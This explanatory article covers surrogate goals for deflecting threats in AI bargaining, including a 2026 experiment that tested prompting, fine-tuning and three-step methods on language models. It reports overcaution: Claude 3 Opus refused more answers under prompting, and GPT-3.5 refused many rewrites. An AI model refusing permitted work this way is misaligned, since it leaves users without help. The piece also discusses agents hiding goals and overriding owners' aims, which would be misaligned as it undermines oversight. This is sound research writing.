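Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research list *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Baumann imagines a woman called Alice who wants to avoid death threats. She comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across, hoping that extortionists will threaten to make one instead of threatening to kill her. People can't easily change what they care about in this way, so Baumann thinks the idea is more realistic for AI systems.

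A surrogate goal is one way to achieve a safe Pareto improvement, since it is meant to leave neither side worse off. A policy of refusing all threats, by contrast, makes threats less profitable. Baumann points out that threateners might punish a target for adopting such a policy, and would aim the punishment at something the target really cares about.

### What has to match

The harmless threat has to cost the threatener about as much as the harmful one. If platinum spheres were very expensive to make, extortionists would go on threatening Alice's life, and if they were very cheap, she would face more threats than before. The cost of the spheres could also change as mining technology improved. Burning money avoids much of this problem, because burning $100 always costs $100. A rival that wants to raise the stakes can also burn more money, whereas someone who can threaten to make only one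 sphere might add a death threat instead.

The agent also has to respond to both threats in the same way. If it gives in with probability p to a demand for D dollars, and carrying out the threat costs the rival c dollars, the rival gains

p × D − (1 − p) × c

on average. In the example this is 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100, or $80. If the agent gave in to the threat of burning money only 57% of the time, the rival would gain $71 from it and would do better to threaten advertising. To make up for this gap of three percentage points, the agent would have to respond in the same way to a threat to burn only $79.

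Finally, the rival has to believe that the agent has the goal. If it suspects a trick, it will threaten to advertise, and the owner will be no better protected than before.

The goal shouldn't affect the agent's behavior when nobody is making a threat, or the agent might waste the owner's money protecting other people's banknotes. Baumann suggests a goal that becomes active only in response to a threat. The agent must then distinguish threats from ordinary offers, which is difficult for the reasons discussed earlier.

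### Four ways to build it

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (April 2026) tested whether language models can treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios, which the researchers checked and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo demands that a restaurant owner buy an expensive listing in its directory. ScamCo threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumors about him in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount in the surrogate version.

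The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In preliminary tests, some models had seemed to ignore every threat and others had given in to pointless ones. The researchers therefore told the models to act rationally on the user's behalf, ignore threats that would do no harm, and give in when refusing would lead to far too much harm. With these instructions, how often the models gave in varied by scenario. Their default behavior partly reflects the instructions, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary chatbot would give in.

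Oesterheld and colleagues compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** A long instruction tells the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 exactly like a threatener spending $1,000 to harm the user. It includes short examples of when this applies.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on examples of the desired responses. In one version, they took its own answers to ordinary threats and trained it to give the same answers to the matching surrogate threats.
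- **Three separate steps.** A model first checks whether someone is threatening to burn their own money. If so, it rewrites the text as an ordinary threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. It then responds to the rewritten text, without any instructions about surrogate goals.
- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This works in the same way, except that a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the purpose does the rewriting.

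Success means matching a probability. If a model originally gave in to ScamCo's threat to spread rumors a quarter of the time, it should now give in to the threat to burn money a quarter of the time. The researchers measured the error as the average, over all scenarios, of

(q − p)²,

where p is the original chance of giving in to the ordinary threat and q is the chance of giving in to the surrogate threat after the change. An error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about three percentage points.

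The researchers estimated each probability from 20 responses, so chance alone could make two identical probabilities look different. For example, if both were really 50%, the squared gap between the two estimates would average 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this random error, so a good method can score slightly below zero.

### Results and side effects

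The table compares fine-tuning, the three-step method and prompting on all the main tests. Fine-tuning matched the original behavior most closely, with the three-step method a close second. Prompting did much worse than both. The version with a trained translator also did better than prompting.

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Much worse | Best | Close second |
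| Response to ordinary threats | Changed noticeably | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Resistance to pointless threats | Varied by model | Good | Good |
| Typical change when nobody makes a threat | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without | About 9 points | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Scores on standard benchmarks | Sometimes much lower | Little or no change | Little or no change |

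The small difference between fine-tuning and the three-step method is hard to interpret because the strong results for the two methods come largely from different models. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5 and tested it on about 32 scenarios not used in training. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that they got results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from GPT-4, a more capable model. This makes sense because the aim was to preserve how GPT-3.5 already responded to threats, even if a better negotiator would have responded differently.

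The test with pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, checked whether a method had simply taught the model to take any threat seriously.

Another test used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, such as a protest in which an artist plans to set fire to banknotes. The model could try to save the money or do something else. Ideally, the surrogate goal would not change the model's choices, and the three-step method changed them least.

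The researchers also tested the models on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. With the prompting method, Claude 3 Opus scored much lower on the tests of ability, apparently because it refused to answer more often, while GPT-4's scores didn't fall. Prompting also lowered the truthfulness scores of a few models. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect.

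Oesterheld and colleagues concluded that the three-step method was best overall because it had the fewest side effects. Its design helps explain this, since the model that responds never receives the instructions about burning money, whereas prompting includes them even when the task is a mathematics problem. If the detector finds no threat to burn money, the model works as usual. If it finds one, the method translates it into an ordinary threat before passing it to the model, so the response should be right if the translation is accurate.

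The results are a proof of concept. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and all three models named above were about two years old when the paper appeared. Newer models would probably be better at detection and translation, but they may also respond differently to threats.

The threats in the experiment were fixed texts, so no opponent could adapt, and the model could only give in or refuse. A real threatener could choose between the two kinds of threat, try different wordings, or look for cases that the detector gets wrong. For example, it might announce that it will burn $10,000 and then burn counterfeit notes. The researchers suggest that a future test could measure how much money other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

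More complicated disputes would also be harder to translate. The shop owner could respond to hostile advertising with a positive campaign of her own, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a pile of burning banknotes would be.

### Whether a threatener would switch

If both threats are equally profitable, a threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one. DiGiovanni suggests solving this with a small discount, where the target responds to the harmless threat exactly as it would to a harmful threat that costs slightly more to carry out. In the example, the agent could treat a threat to burn $99 like a threat to spend $100 on advertising. The rival would then gain slightly more by threatening to burn money. It might also demand slightly more, so the owner gives up a little in return for much greater safety.

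A larger discount may be necessary if the rival doubts that the agent will respond as promised, since the rival then takes a risk by making the harmless threat. The rival may also know things that the owner doesn't. Baumann observes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) that the target may think a surrogate threat is more attractive to the threatener than the original threat when it isn't.

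Suppose that $100 of hostile advertising has a net cost to a rival of between $60 and $140, because it may win customers or damage the rival's own reputation. Only the rival knows the true figure, and every figure in the range is equally likely. If the agent treats burning $100 like the advertising, half of all rivals will still prefer to advertise. If the agent treats burning $80 that way, a quarter will, and if it treats burning $60 that way, none will.

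The larger discount protects the owner more, but it also makes threats more profitable. Suppose a rival considers demanding only $50, and the agent would give in 60% of the time. If the rival has to spend $100 when the agent refuses, it loses $10 on average and does better not to threaten. If it has to burn only $60, it gains $6 on average, so it makes the threat.

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this kind of problem, in which only the threatener knows how much other people's reactions will harm it. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) models a case in which both sides are unsure about each other but know how unsure they are.

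### Whether the goal could invite trouble

A surrogate goal might also attract people who couldn't otherwise make a serious threat. Anyone with $100 can threaten to burn it, even if they couldn't run an advertising campaign that costs the shop owner $1,000. If the agent treats all such threats alike, a stranger with no means of hurting the shop owner could extort money from her. To prevent this, the agent would have to consider what harm each threatener could have done. The experiment didn't test this, because each surrogate threat came from someone who also had an ordinary threat available.

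Another objection is that the owner has a reason to undermine the arrangement. Once rivals threaten only to burn money, refusing costs her nothing, while giving in costs her $200, so she would like her agent to refuse every time. But a rival that foresees this will go back to threatening to advertise. If her agent still refuses every time, she loses $1,000 whenever such a rival carries out its threat, compared with an average of $520 before she had the idea.

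Defenders reply that she must commit to giving in as often as she would have if surrogate goals didn't exist. Critics doubt that anyone could check this, since it depends on what she would have done in a very different world. She might become tougher without meaning to. If owners with tougher agents made more money, others would copy them, and agents in general would become tougher even if nobody planned it.

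This is less of a problem in an isolated dispute. For example, two companies could each send their usual lawyer and sign a contract that pays the lawyers as if the harmless outcomes were harmful. The lawyers would know that the companies didn't care about these outcomes, but would still have a financial reason to take them seriously. A company could cheat by hiring an unusually aggressive lawyer, but this would be harder to hide if it normally used someone else.

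The timing of the surrogate goal matters for the same reason. DiGiovanni notes that if an agent adopts the goal before making any other bargaining commitments, it will already care about the harmless threat when it chooses them. If the owner decides how tough to be before the agent adopts the goal, she does so knowing that the threats won't hurt her.

This exposes a weakness of the three-step method. The method has few side effects because it changes how a model responds to one kind of threat without giving the model a lasting goal. But the owner still makes all the other decisions, including whether to replace the model with a tougher one. An agent that really cared about burned money and controlled those decisions itself would be more reliable, but also more likely to interfere with the owner's other aims.

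### How others could verify it

People usually learn what someone cares about by watching what they do. For example, someone who takes great trouble to avoid danger evidently wants to live. But a good surrogate goal doesn't affect everyday behavior, so others can't learn about it this way. Baumann points out that the agent could spend some resources on the goal to make it believable, but this would waste resources the goal is meant to save.

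Once the agent has adopted the goal, it also has a reason to hide it, because rivals who know that the agent really cares about burned money can threaten to burn some. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the goal before adopting it.

AI systems may have an advantage here, because their developers could let others inspect them or run copies of them. The three-step method should be easier to inspect than a fine-tuned model, since the detector and translator are separate parts that a rival could test on its own examples. The rival would still need to know that the owner was using the same system in the real negotiation. DiGiovanni hopes it might be enough to verify what an agent's goal is and that it is in full control, without checking how it would have behaved in other circumstances, but lists this as an open question.

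Even a surrogate goal that others have verified may not last. Alice could avoid threats to make platinum spheres by dropping that goal, or by adopting another surrogate goal to protect it. Baumann reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considered a similar idea independently, rejected it for this reason. Baumann thinks the problem is solvable. Alice could also care about keeping her new goals, although she might later have good reasons to change them. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, because it could follow a policy of taking the harmless threat seriously.

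When a threat has more than one target, the targets need to coordinate their choice of surrogate goals. Alice's relatives also want her to live, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat against Alice's, such as making a platinum sphere, affects only her, and an extortionist may prefer the death threat because it affects them all. If they all adopt the same goal, a threat aimed at one relative may lead the others to give in as well, even when they wouldn't have cared about the original threat. Baumann suggests choosing surrogate goals that overlap between agents as much as their original goals do, but doesn't know how separate agents would agree on them.
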